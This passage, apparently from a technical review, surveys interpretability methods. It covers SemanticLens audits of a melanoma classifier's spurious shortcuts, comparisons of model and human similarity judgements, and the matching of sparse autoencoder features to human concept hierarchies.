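valid score = highest value of s(c, θ_k) − s(c₀, θ_k) over all valid concepts c

spurious score = highest value of s(c, θ_k) − s(c₀, θ_k) over all spurious concepts c

The baseline c₀ is the embedding of an empty description. Suppose a neuron's closest valid concept is "blue-white veil", with a similarity of 0.30, and its closest spurious concept is "ruler", with a similarity of 0.18. If its similarity to the empty description is 0.20, its valid score is 0.10 and its spurious score is −0.02, so it counts as a valid neuron.

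The alignment scores show what a neuron responds to, while concept relevance propagation estimates how much the neuron contributes to a decision. This method starts with the network's score for an answer and works backwards through the layers, dividing the score among the neurons according to their contributions. In the fruit classifier, the red apple's total of 15 comes from 6 for the first number and 3×3 = 9 for the second, so their shares are 40% and 60%. The method can also start from a single neuron to show which parts of an image activated it, and SemanticLens uses this to crop its examples.

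Dreyer and colleagues first tried this on a network that sorts everyday photographs into 1,000 classes. For the class "ox", some important neurons matched no concept on their initial list. When they looked at the images that activated three of these neurons, they found Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all of which often appear in the dataset's pictures of oxen. They then generated pictures with no ox in them. Palm trees, an Indian person or a cart alone rarely misled the network, but when all three appeared together, the network ranked "ox" among its top five answers for over half of the pictures.

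This is stronger evidence than the labels alone because it shows that the unintended concepts can change the output. SemanticLens can identify a neuron that matches nothing on the list, but a person still has to recognise what the neuron's images have in common.

### The melanoma audit

Dreyer and colleagues used the ABCDE rule as their human reference for melanoma. The letters stand for asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolving, and doctors use them as a guide to visible signs of the disease. To compare the rule with neurons, the researchers wrote short descriptions for each letter.

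| Part of the rule | Some of the descriptions |
|---|---|
| Asymmetry | asymmetric lesion, irregular pigment network |
| Border | ragged border, notched border |
| Colour | blue-white veil, shades of brown |
| Diameter | large lesion, larger than 6mm |
| Evolving | crusty surface, bleeding, growing |

The researchers added descriptions, such as "regular border", of harmless lesions and other skin diseases. They also added spurious concepts, including hair, rulers, band-aids, red skin and ink markings.

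This translation loses some of the rule. "Evolving" refers to change over time, which a single photograph cannot show, so a crusty or bleeding surface is used as a substitute. A lesion's width in millimetres is also hard to judge from a magnified photograph without a scale, yet measurement scales are on the spurious list. A classifier could use a scale bar legitimately, to work out a lesion's size, or it could treat the bar's presence as a sign of melanoma. The label "measurement scale bar" does not distinguish between these uses.

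The classifier was a VGG-16, an older type of image network, trained to separate melanomas from all other lesions in the public ISIC 2019 dataset. An image-text model specialised in skin lesions supplied the embeddings. Several neurons matched concepts that a dermatologist would accept, including blue-white veil and irregular streaks for melanoma and regular borders for harmless lesions. Others matched a measurement scale bar, a blue band-aid and red skin. Concept relevance propagation showed that the classifier relied strongly on red skin and band-aids for "not melanoma" predictions. It relied slightly more on scale bars for "melanoma" predictions than for "not melanoma" ones.

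Band-aids and red skin were effective shortcuts in this dataset because none of the test photographs that contained them showed a melanoma. A classifier that treated a band-aid as a sign of a harmless lesion would make no test errors as a result, but it could miss a melanoma next to a band-aid in a clinic. The relevance figures do not show how often the classifier depended on these neurons, because Dreyer and colleagues report each neuron's highest relevance on any test image, and one unusual photograph could produce a high value.

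They tried two corrections. The first was to switch off 40 neurons that they had labelled as spurious, out of the 512 in the layer before the output. The second was to retrain the network after removing the training photographs that contained the unwanted objects and adding artificial versions of these objects to other photographs. They added the objects at random because an object that appears equally often on melanomas and harmless lesions doesn't help to predict the diagnosis.

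Both corrections slightly improved accuracy on photographs without artefacts, especially for melanomas, where it rose from 71.4% to 72.8%. This gain is weak evidence that the classifier has stopped using artefacts as shortcuts, because these photographs contain none. Dreyer and colleagues therefore added band-aids, rulers or a reddish tint to clean photographs and measured how much accuracy fell. Only retraining made the network much less sensitive to these additions. With the 40 neurons switched off, the tint still reduced accuracy on non-melanoma lesions by more than 20%.

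One likely explanation is that neurons without a spurious label also carried information about the artefacts. If so, the audit found real shortcuts but missed some of the neurons that encoded them. The red tint is harder to interpret than the pasted rulers because it covered the whole photograph, including the lesion, whose colour is a legitimate sign under the ABCDE rule. A ruler copied from another photograph gives no information about the size of the new lesion, so adding one would not justify a change in output from a classifier that used rulers only to measure size.

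### Whether the labels are reliable

The main objection to SemanticLens is that it compares one model's concepts with another's. People write the concepts, but an image-text model determines how well each neuron matches them. If that model has learned from photographs in which band-aids usually cover harmless lesions, it might represent band-aids and harmless lesions as similar. The audit could then label a band-aid neuron as a sign of a harmless lesion and miss the problem.

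Dreyer and colleagues answer that similarity measured with such models largely matches human judgement. They recruited more than 218 people online and showed them sets of images that activated particular neurons. In one task, participants saw three sets, two of them from the same neuron, and had to pick the odd one out. They chose correctly 85.6% of the time, while a calculation using embeddings was right over 97% of the time. In these studies, the researchers' measures of how clear or similar the sets were correlated with human judgements at above 0.74.

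This supports using embeddings to group neurons, but it supports the melanoma labels less strongly. The participants looked at everyday photographs, and most of them probably could not have judged whether a lesion had an irregular pigment network. They also compared images with other images, while the audit depends on matching images with words. Dreyer and colleagues note that online participants tend to rush, and they kept only 59 of 108 sets of results from the odd-one-out study after excluding those that looked careless.

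Four of the people who developed SemanticLens later worked on another weakness, which would affect even a perfect image-text model. The images that activate a neuron most may share something that the neuron does not respond to. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron whose most activating images nearly all contain spiders. Other methods labeled it a spider neuron, but it responded strongly to a web without a spider and only weakly to generated pictures of spiders.

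Their solution is to give each activating image a partner, the most similar image that activates the neuron less than average. If p is the embedding of the activating image and n that of its partner, both scaled to length 1, the method replaces p with

p − γ(p · n)n

The subtracted part is what the two images have in common, and γ sets how much of it to remove. For the web neuron, the partner images show insects and spiders without webs, so "spider" largely cancels out and "spider web" remains.

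Subtracting too much can cause other errors. One neuron responded to elephants, but its partner images showed other animals from the same habitat. Full subtraction (γ = 1) removed so much of the "animal" part that the neuron was labeled "elephant tree", a kind of plant. With γ = 0.5, the label was "African elephant".

Bouanani and colleagues also tested their method on skin lesions. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a skin-lesion version of CLIP and labelled 64 of its features. The candidate labels were the names of eight diagnoses, plus phrases that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote when given either the activating images alone or both sets of images. To score a label, they used a second image-text model for dermatology to estimate how well the label fitted each test photograph, then correlated these estimates with the feature's activation.

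| Labelling method | Diagnosis names only | Plus phrases from activating images | Plus phrases from both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticLens | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Contrastive method, γ = 1 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Contrastive method, γ = 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Full subtraction works less well here than half subtraction because photographs of skin lesions are so alike. The activating images and their partners had an average cosine similarity of 0.96. At that similarity, full subtraction leaves only 28% of the original embedding's length, and much of what remains may be noise.

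The contrastive method corrected some labels. One feature's top images were all the same type of close-up photograph, and several methods labeled it with that type. The partner images were also close-ups of that type, so the contrastive method rejected this label and chose "longitudinal nail streaks". But a correlation of 0.25 is still low, and even the best labels predicted only a small part of when a feature was active. With standard errors of 0.02 to 0.03, some of the differences in the table may be due to chance.

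These scores also come from an image-text model, so the original objection still applies. Bouanani and colleagues acknowledge that their method inherits the biases and blind spots of such models, and recommend that medical experts assess the labels.

### Classifiers with known targets

Researchers can also test an audit by running it on a classifier whose reasoning they already know. Rahman and colleagues did this for TCAV, though not for SemanticLens. Their human reference was the 7-point checklist, another guide to melanoma that lists seven structures visible under magnification. They trained each control classifier to detect one of these structures instead of melanoma, then checked whether an audit could identify which one.

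The researchers compared TCAV with an audit based on generated images. A diffusion model, which creates images by gradually removing noise, learned to draw skin lesions from seven numbers, one for each structure on the checklist. The researchers raised one number from 0 to 1 while keeping the other six and the starting noise fixed, and recorded how the classifier's output changed. This method changes the image itself, whereas TCAV estimates the effect of a small change in the classifier's activations.

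The first controls failed because of how the researchers had built them. One was supposed to detect a blue-whitish veil and was trained on photographs with high and low veil scores. Another model had supplied the scores, and nearly all were close to zero, with only 41 of 33,126 photographs reaching 0.5. The two groups therefore differed by just 0.33 standard deviations in the veil score, but by 1.22 in the score for blood vessels. In the image-based audit, the control responded much more to blood vessels than to the veil, so the audit failed the test. The audit had probably identified what the control learned, and the mistake was in the control's label.

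TCAV passed the test on the same faulty control. Its veil examples came from the same scores as the classifier's training labels, so both contained the same mixture of veil and blood vessels. A concept and a classifier's supposed target can therefore share a name even when neither matches what a dermatologist means by it.

Rahman and colleagues then built better controls for four structures: pigment network, blood vessels, pigmentation and regression (areas where the lesion has partly disappeared). They paired photographs that differed in one structure but had similar scores for the other six, and trained four classifiers for each structure. The image-based audit identified the target structure for all 16 classifiers, while TCAV identified it for 11. The methods had different pass marks, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much better one is than the other.

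Some of TCAV's problems come from the layers that Rahman and colleagues tested. In two of the three network types, only averaging and a linear step follow the last layer, so the gradient is the same for every image. The fruit classifier also has a constant gradient. If a probe learned (3, −0.9) for roundness instead of (3, −1), the sensitivity before scaling would rise from 0 to 0.3 for every photograph, and the TCAV score would jump from 0 to 1. In a common implementation of TCAV, 95.8% of the scores were exactly 0 or 1. But the constant gradient cannot explain most of the failures, since four of the five were in vision transformers, the one network type without it.

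The image-based audit has a different weakness, because changing one structure also changed others. Raising the number for pigmentation increased a separate model's pigmentation score by 3.2 standard deviations, but its veil score by 7.2. Rahman and colleagues also ran the audit on 18 classifiers trained on shuffled melanoma labels, which had no real diagnosis to learn. Four of these would have passed the test as pigmentation detectors. To be convincing, a classifier's response therefore has to be clearly larger than the responses of classifiers trained on shuffled labels.

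They then used that comparison to audit real melanoma classifiers. Raising pigmentation increased the melanoma score in all 15 classifiers trained on one dataset and all six trained on another. In the first group, the average increase was 3.12 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds of melanoma by about 23. In scale-free units, the response was about four times that of the classifiers with shuffled labels. Changing only the picture's overall colour also changed the melanoma score, in line with an earlier audit by DeGrave and colleagues, which found that classifiers used pigmentation patterns, as dermatologists do, but also background skin texture and colour balance.

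The pigmentation result may be a mismatch with the checklist, which treats an atypical pigment network and atypical blood vessels as major signs and irregular pigmentation as a minor one. The six classifiers in the main audit hardly responded on average when the researchers increased the pigment network. Further analysis suggested that the classifiers did respond to blood vessels, but that accompanying changes in other structures had partly hidden this response. Dermatologists did not examine the generated pictures, so the pictures may also have failed to show the atypical forms the checklist describes.

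## Comparing image models with human judgements of similarity

A checklist covers only the concepts that experts have put into words. People can also judge that two things are alike without saying why, so researchers can use these judgements as a human reference without listing any concepts. They collect judgements for a set of pictures, calculate how similar a model's activations are between those pictures, and compare the two sets of similarities.

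### The odd-one-out task

In the odd-one-out task, a participant sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. The third object provides context. For example, a lizard and a dog seem more alike next to a fern than next to a snake. The similarity of two objects is the proportion of times participants keep them together, across many different third objects.

Human choices usually come from THINGS, a database of object photographs. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets* describes 4.70 million judgements covering up to 1,854 objects. There are about 1.06 billion ways to choose three objects from 1,854, so these judgements cover less than half a percent of them.

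A network can do the same task without any instructions. Researchers compute the dot product of its activations for each pair of the three pictures and keep the pair with the highest value together. Suppose a network computes two numbers for each picture, one for greenness and one for animal features, and its activations are (2, 1) for a lizard, (2, 0) for a fern and (0, 2) for a dog. The lizard and the fern have the highest dot product, 4, so they are kept together.

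| Pair kept together | Dot product | Network's probability | Share of people (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard and fern | 4 | 86.7% | 20% |
| Lizard and dog | 2 | 11.7% | 70% |
| Fern and dog | 0 | 1.6% | 10% |

The network picks the dog as the odd one out, while most people pick the fern. The probabilities come from the formula

q(a, b) = exp(S_ab) / (sum of exp(S) over the three pairs)

where S_ab is the dot product of objects a and b. A model's odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets for which it makes the same choice as a person. Guessing would score 33%. Because people often disagree with each other, the highest score a model can expect on THINGS is about 67%, a limit known as the noise ceiling.

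### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares all pairs of objects at once. Researchers build one table of similarities for people and another for the model, with a row and a column for every object, and correlate the two. With 1,854 objects, each table covers about 1.7 million pairs. The fruit classifier scored fairly well on RSA despite its errors.

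Many studies use Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the values. For n pairs without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. In the example, lizard and fern rank first for the network and second for people, lizard and dog rank the other way round, and fern and dog rank last for both. The result is 1 − 6×2/(3×8) = 0.5. A single score like this does not show which objects caused the disagreement, or that greenness was the reason for it.

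### Training models on human similarities

*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) reports judgements from 473 people on three kinds of triplet, chosen to test different levels of generality. Coarse triplets contained objects from broadly different categories, fine ones contained objects from the same category, and class-boundary ones contained two objects from one class and one from another. The table shows the range of accuracy across several image models, before and after training to imitate human judgements.

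| Type of triplet | Before | After | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Class boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The models often recognised class boundaries but had trouble with the broader relations between classes. Boggust and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they compared a classifier's mistakes with an abstraction graph. Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that models capture local similarities better than global ones, but not all of their results fit this. DINOv2, a model trained on unlabelled pictures, fell further below human agreement on fine triplets (8.2 percentage points) than on coarse ones (4.5 points).

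To correct the mismatch, the researchers first built a "teacher" from an existing image model. They changed each of its activations x to

x′ = Wx + b

and chose the grid of weights W and the constants b so that the new dot products predicted human choices on THINGS. Training minimised the average of

sum over the three pairs of p log(p/q)

where p is the estimated probability that people keep a pair together and q is the model's probability. A penalty kept W close to a uniform stretching of the whole space, so that pictures would mostly keep their nearest neighbours.

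Halving the greenness number in the lizard example has a similar effect. The activations become (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 2), and the probability of keeping the lizard with the dog rises from 11.7% to 66.5%. The loss for this triplet falls from 1.14 to 0.006. The change gives more weight to the information about animals that the network already had, without adding any.

The finished teacher matched 61.7% of human choices on THINGS. Muttenthaler and colleagues then used it to label ten million triplets from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, which gave them far more training data than they could have collected from people. They fine-tuned other models on these triplets to reproduce the teacher's probabilities.

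On coarse triplets, the fine-tuned models agreed with the majority choice more often than individual people did. Fine-tuning also made the models' uncertainty match people's more closely. The correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times on these triplets rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 to about 0.5.

Models trained on imitated human judgements can be expected to agree better with people, so their results on other tasks are more informative. When the models had only one labelled example of each class, fine-tuning improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. It also helped every model on tests where the training and test pictures showed different subtypes of a category. On a set of photographs chosen because models tend to misclassify them, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

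These gains suggest that the models relied less on cues that fail on unfamiliar pictures, but not which cues these were. One classifier's activations give some indication, as those for lizards were close to those for some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds, and moved closer to those for other animals after fine-tuning.

However, human judgements are not always the right target. Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that similarity judgements may vary between individuals and cultures, and that they contain errors and contradictions.

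### The dimensions behind the choices

Two systems can make the same choice for different reasons. A person may keep a lizard and a frog together because both are animals, while a network does so because both are green. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) developed a way to detect this. They took VGG-16, the same type of network as in the SemanticLens melanoma audit, and used the activations just before its output layer to calculate its choices for 20 million triplets.

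They then described each object with a list of numbers, fitting one set of lists to the network's choices and another to the human choices from THINGS. The numbers are zero or positive, most of them close to zero, and the dot products of the lists predict which objects stay together. The lists had 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people. Raters could interpret many of the dimensions, such as food or round things, by looking at the objects with the highest values.

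The two similarity tables had a moderate correlation of 0.55, but their underlying dimensions differed. Most human dimensions were semantic, meaning they concerned what an object is or what people know about it. The network had more visual dimensions, such as colour and shape, and more that mixed visual and semantic properties. Four other networks also had a visual bias. The bias was smaller in CLIP, the model trained on pictures with captions.

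Even dimensions that seemed to match could have different meanings. In one pair related to animals, the human dimension was consistently high for animals. The network's dimension was very low for some animals but high for cages and mesh, perhaps because animals often appear behind them in photographs. Labelling both dimensions "animal" would have hidden this difference.

Mahner and colleagues removed dimensions one at a time and recalculated the probabilities to find which dimension mattered most to a choice. In the lizard, fern and dog example, removing greenness leaves only the lizard and the dog with a positive dot product, so the network's choice changes to the fern. Across ten million triplets, semantic dimensions mattered most for human choices, while visual and mixed dimensions mattered most for the network's. In a sizeable share of cases, people and the network made the same choice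 using very different dimensions, and odd-one-out accuracy would count these cases as agreement.

This is good evidence that similarity judgements differ, but less direct evidence about how VGG-16 classifies pictures. The dot products treat every number in the activation equally, whereas the output layer gives some numbers more weight. Some methods therefore weight the numbers by their importance to the task when measuring similarity.

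Human similarity judgements also depend on what people are asked to compare. The THINGS participants judged intuitively, without being told to focus on appearance or meaning. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* had separate groups judge 190 objects by their appearance, by attributes such as their function, or by where one would find them. A model that seems too visual compared with the THINGS participants might match the group that judged appearance well.

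In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave the same kind of task to language models, including multimodal ones, which accept images as well as text. They collected 4.7 million choices about the 1,854 objects and used them to describe each object along 66 dimensions. The dimensions were interpretable, grouped objects much as people do, and corresponded to activity in brain regions that respond to particular categories, such as faces or places. Xinhua (2025), the Chinese news agency, reported that the multimodal models' choices were more consistent with human choices than the other models' were.

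Du and colleagues conclude that the models' representations are fundamentally similar to human ones but not identical. However, their descriptions of these representations summarise the models' answers, while Mahner and colleagues started from activations. A language model may have learned from text which objects people consider similar, and could use that knowledge in this task without grouping objects the same way in others.

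### Compression and meaning in language models

Grouping objects into categories takes less information than describing each one, but it loses detail. The word "bird" covers thousands of species and leaves out how they differ. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and more than 40 language models make this trade-off. The human data came from classic psychology experiments in which people rated how well 1,049 items fitted 34 categories.

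The researchers clustered each model's activations for these items and measured how well the clusters matched the human categories. On a scale where 0 is the match expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models reached about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million weights, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger.

The match was much weaker within categories. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so a model with a similar concept might place "robin" closer to "bird" than it places "penguin". The correlation between this closeness and human typicality ratings was below 0.2 for most models. The layers that separated categories best were worse at capturing typicality.

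To measure the trade-off itself, Shani and colleagues scored each way of grouping the items with

L = I(X; C) + β × (average squared distance from each item to the centre of its group)

Lower scores are better. The distance term measures how much detail the grouping loses, and β sets its importance. The other term, I(X; C), is the number of bits that an item's group reveals about which item it is:

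I(X; C) = log₂ N − (1/N) × sum over groups of n log₂ n

where N is the number of items and n the size of each group. Putting eight items into two groups of four gives 3 − 2 = 1 bit. Leaving each item in a group of its own gives 3 bits and no loss of detail, while a single group gives 0 bits and the greatest loss.

The models' clusters always scored better than the human categories. Shani and colleagues infer that models favour statistical compression, while people keep less efficient categories because these help with flexible reasoning. The method may explain part of the gap. The clustering algorithm, k-means, forms clusters by minimising squared distances to their centres, and scores on the second term are better when these distances are small. People did not form their categories to minimise this quantity. The weak typicality result does not have this problem, so it is better evidence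 that the models organise concepts differently from people.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that neural networks' representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality as the networks become more capable. They found that better-performing language models had representations more similar to those of image models, even though the two kinds of model had learned from different types of data. If all models did converge in this way, comparing each new one with people might become less necessary.

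Some comparisons with people fit this idea. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found that language models' representations of concepts converged on a shared structure, which predicted human judgements and resembled patterns of brain activity. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* reported that people's similarity judgements about pictures and about language also share a structure, which models built on language models accounted for best.

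Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some of the evidence might come from how researchers measure similarity. A common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which resembles RSA. In its linear version, researchers subtract the average activation, build a table of dot products for each model, K and L, and calculate

CKA = (sum of K_ij L_ij) / √(sum of K_ij² × sum of L_ij²)

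When activations contain many numbers and there are few inputs, even unrelated random data can produce similarity scores well above zero. Larger models have longer activations, which alone raises their scores. Studies also tend to report the best match between any two layers, so models with more layers are more likely to get a high score by chance.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the inputs of one model, so that a picture no longer lined up with its own caption. They repeated this many times to find a threshold τ that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceeded, then rescaled the real score s:

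calibrated score = max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

A score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14. When a study reports the best match between layers, the best match is also computed for each shuffle.

They applied this to 204 pairs of image and language models. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's performance from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed at about 0.85 for a measure that counts how many of an input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models come to agree on which inputs are close to each other but not on the distances between them.

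Models may still be converging globally, because Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Plato to Aristotle* that calibrating the best match over layers can itself remove the upward trend in CKA. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the global and local measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast between them hard to interpret. The evidence for shared neighbours is therefore stronger than the evidence for a shared overall geometry.

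Even complete convergence would not show that models had learned the intended concepts. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that models may agree because they have learned the same spurious correlations. For example, two networks trained on the fruit packer's photographs could agree because both use colour as a shortcut.

### Similar representations and different reasoning

Two models can also share representations but use them differently. Suppose a second fruit classifier computes the same activations as the packer's, but its last step uses roundness instead of redness. The similarity score would be perfect, yet the two classifiers would disagree about yellow apples and lemons in red light.

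Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, looked for this kind of difference in 16 language models, using 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. In the main group of 14 models, the average CKA between pairs was 0.897 on problems that most models got wrong and 0.830 on those that most got right. Pairs that gave different answers had more similar representations (0.951) than pairs that gave the same answer (0.906). In mathematics, however, representations were more similar on easy problems.

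Usama and Chang also split each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict better than chance whether the answer would be correct. Similarity was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that the models encode problems in similar ways but produce answers differently. The split is rough, however, because the model may not settle on an answer at the layer where a probe first succeeds.

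The CKA values are hard to interpret. Networks with random weights scored 0.864 with each other, while trained networks scored 0.612, so much of the similarity may come from the networks' design or the shared inputs. The groups of easy and hard problems contained only about 200 problems each, and Gröger and colleagues' work suggests that uncalibrated CKA is unreliable with so few inputs. These limitations weaken Usama and Chang's explanation of the differences, but they are also another reason not to treat a high score as evidence of shared reasoning.

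### Capability and human interpretability

More capable models do not necessarily have concepts that people find easier to understand. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested this with six image models in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. Two were ordinary classifiers trained on labelled pictures, and four were foundation models, which learn from broad data and serve as a starting point for many tasks. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features from each model and analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people.

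In one task, participants saw pictures that strongly activated a feature, with heat maps showing where. They then clicked on the part of a new picture where they expected the feature to respond. In another task, they described the feature in words. The larger classifier scored 86 on the clicking task, where 50 is chance, while the four foundation models of similar size scored between 71 and 80. Participants' descriptions of the classifier's features also fitted the pictures better and varied less from person to person.

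Interpretability had no statistically significant correlation with performance on any of three vision tasks. Colin and colleagues take this to mean that the two are largely unrelated, but six models are too few to establish that. The correlations with accuracy in classifying pictures and in dividing them into labelled regions were all negative, between −0.48 and −0.77, so there could still be a trade-off.

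Features were easier to understand when they responded to small, well-defined parts of a picture, and in models whose similarities matched human judgements on THINGS. The correlation between this match and the clicking scores was 0.84. Agreement on finer visual similarities showed no such relationship. Training on coarse human similarities, as Muttenthaler and colleagues did, might therefore make features easier to understand, although Colin and colleagues did not test this.

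People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had understood a feature. Participants were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, but those features had the lowest clicking scores and the least agreement between different people's descriptions.

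## Matching sparse autoencoder features to human categories

A sparse autoencoder feature can be easy to describe even when the description is wrong about many of the inputs that activate it. Someone might label a feature "words starting with b" because its ten strongest inputs all start with b. The label fits only if the feature is also active on the other words that start with b and inactive on everything else. Zhang and colleagues measure this fit by treating the human concept and the feature as sets of inputs. The concept's set, C, contains the inputs that people would give a certain label, and the feature's set, θ, contains the inputs on which its activation is above zero.

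### Detection, separation and approximation

A feature detects a concept if it is active on every input that belongs to the concept. If C is the set of those inputs and θ is the set of inputs on which the feature is active, this means that C \ θ is empty. This standard is weak, because a feature that is active on every input detects every concept. To separate the concept, the feature must also be inactive on all other inputs in the data, so that θ equals C.

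Approximation extends the test to activations that do not occur in the data. A feature that separates apples from lemons could also be active for things that are neither. It approximates the concept if

ν(C Δ θ) ≤ ε

where C Δ θ contains the points that belong to one set but not the other, ν is the probability of drawing such a point from the whole activation space, and ε is the permitted error.

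Trained features rarely meet these standards exactly, so Zhang and colleagues score them with

F1 = 2 × |C ∩ θ| / (|C| + |θ|)

which is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. If 100 words start with b, a feature that is active on 60 of them and on 40 other words scores 2×60/(100 + 100) = 0.6.

### When one feature is enough

In the basic kind of SAE, each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, which is a straight line when activations contain only two numbers. One feature can therefore separate a concept C from the rest of the data, D, exactly when

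Conv(C) ∩ cl(Conv(D)) = ∅

Conv(C), the convex hull, is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the concept's points. The symbol cl adds the region's edge, which matters only for infinite sets. The condition requires that the concept's region not overlap the region around everything else.

The fruit classifier's activations were (6, 3) for the red apple, (4, 1) for the yellow apple, (1, 2) for the lemon and (3, 4) for the lemon in red light. "Apple" meets the condition because the line joining the two apples does not cross the line joining the two lemons. "Fruit of its usual colour", which covers the red apple and the ordinary lemon, does not meet it because the line joining them crosses the line joining the other two photographs at (3.5, 2.5).

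Several features can succeed where one fails, if the concept is the region where all of them are active. The condition then weakens to

Conv(C) ∩ cl(D) = ∅

so that only the other points themselves, and not the whole region between them, must stay outside the concept's band. Call the two numbers x and y. One feature could be active when 5y − x is above 5, and another when it is below 13. The value is 9 for both fruits of the usual colour, 1 for the yellow apple and 17 for the lemon in red light, so only the first two activate both features. Each feature alone is active on three of the four photographs and seems to have no clear meaning.

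A polysemantic neuron or feature responds to several unrelated things, but several polysemantic features together can still identify a concept precisely. In artificial data where other concepts surrounded the target, Zhang and colleagues got an F1 score of 0.405 from the best single feature and 0.887 from seven. For photographs of tench, a kind of fish, using five features raised the score from 0.446 to 0.768. Their conditions for this show only that suitable features could exist, and training may not find them.

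Top-K SAEs keep only the k strongest features for each input and switch off the rest. Whether a feature is active therefore depends on how strong the others are, so the region where it is active is more complicated than one side of a flat boundary. For 12 of 15 concepts in photographs and restaurant-style reviews, the best overall score came from a single Top-K feature.

### Concept lattices

Matching one concept to one feature leaves out how concepts relate to each other. Zhang and colleagues compare these relations using formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that starts from a table of inputs and their properties. The table below is a small invented example.

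| Word | Feature 1: s near the start | Feature 2: contains "st" | Feature 3: contains t |
|---|---|---|---|
| sun | active | | |
| ask | active | | |
| star | active | active | active |
| stem | active | active | active |
| best | | active | active |
| cat | | | active |

Each node pairs a set of words with a set of features. The features are all those active on every one of the words, and the words are all those that activate every one of the features. Barbiero and colleagues define a concept by the same kind of pairing, with descriptions in place of features. This table has five nodes:

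- all six words, with no features
- sun, ask, star and stem, with feature 1
- star, stem, best and cat, with feature 3
- star, stem and best, with features 2 and 3
- star and stem, with all three features

The nodes form a concept lattice when ordered by which sets of words contain which. In a lattice, unlike a tree, a node can sit below two others when neither contains the other. "Star and stem" is below both feature 1's node and the node for features 2 and 3.

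For a human concept C, f(C) is the set of features active on all its words, and g(f(C)) is the set of words that activate every one of those features. The lattice contains the concept exactly when g(f(C)) is the original set of words. "Starts with st" is in the lattice because "star" and "stem" activate all three features and no other word does. "Starts with s" is not, because "sun", "star" and "stem" share only feature 1, which is also active on "ask". The closest concept in the lattice is "s near the start".

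### Mapping 1,628 human concepts

Zhang and colleagues ran this comparison on 36 SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. The inputs were 168,964 tokens made of English letters, each placed after examples that gave the first letter of other words. The exact procedure failed on real features because they often miss a few tokens, so the tokens shared by all the relevant features left out much of the concept. The researchers therefore used the smallest feature active on at least 70% of a concept's tokens as that concept's node.

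The first test used the 26 letters. Across all the SAEs, only 5% of the letters' nodes closely matched their letter. In 55% of cases, the node held the letter and no other letter but was typically 2.7 times too large. For example, the node for b also contained "getBean" and "listBox". The extra tokens tended to have the letter in second place. An ordinary probe identified the first letter with 95.8% accuracy, so the model did encode that information.

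They then mapped 1,628 concepts, including letters, longer prefixes, capitalisation and 16 handwritten lists of words such as weekdays, and checked whether the nodes kept the relations between the concepts.

| Relation | Example | How often the nodes kept it |
|---|---|---|
| One concept inside another | "starts with st" inside "starts with s" | 0.8% of 58,104 pairs |
| Conjunction of two concepts | "starts with s and follows a space" | 0–4%, where both concepts had a node |
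| Round trip from concept to node and back | "starts with s" returns to "starts with s" | 0.3% of concepts |

In 39% of the pairs in the first row, the two concepts shared a node, so the features did not distinguish them. In another 29%, neither node contained the other. For example, the node for "tw" was the feature for w, which was smaller than the one for t, so "tw" ended up under the wrong letter. Categories based on meaning had the same problem. Weekdays and months had their own features, but when a list like these was paired with its broader group, such as "time", the list's node fell outside the group's node in 60% of pairs. Random subsets of the group, of the same size as the lists, fell outside in only 13% of cases, so list size cannot explain most of the mismatch.

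These figures may understate how well the SAE features match human categories. The test counts an input as belonging to a feature even if the input activates it only weakly, while people usually label features from the strongest inputs. All the tokens also appeared on their own after a spelling exercise, and weekdays might sit closer to "time" in ordinary sentences. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one task, set the thresholds by hand and added some of the analyses after seeing the first results.

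The match was better when they started from the features. For each feature in a sample, they found the smallest broader feature that covered it and had the language model Claude Haiku 5.5 write a rule for both. Where the broader feature was active on fewer than 1% of tokens, 70% of the pairs formed a sensible hierarchy, such as Reuters and CNN under news media. But for 87% of the narrower features, the broader feature was active on more than 10% of tokens, and only 3% of the sampled pairs of that kind formed a sensible hierarchy. So people can find a readable hierarchy among the features by looking selectively, even though the features do not reproduce the human one.

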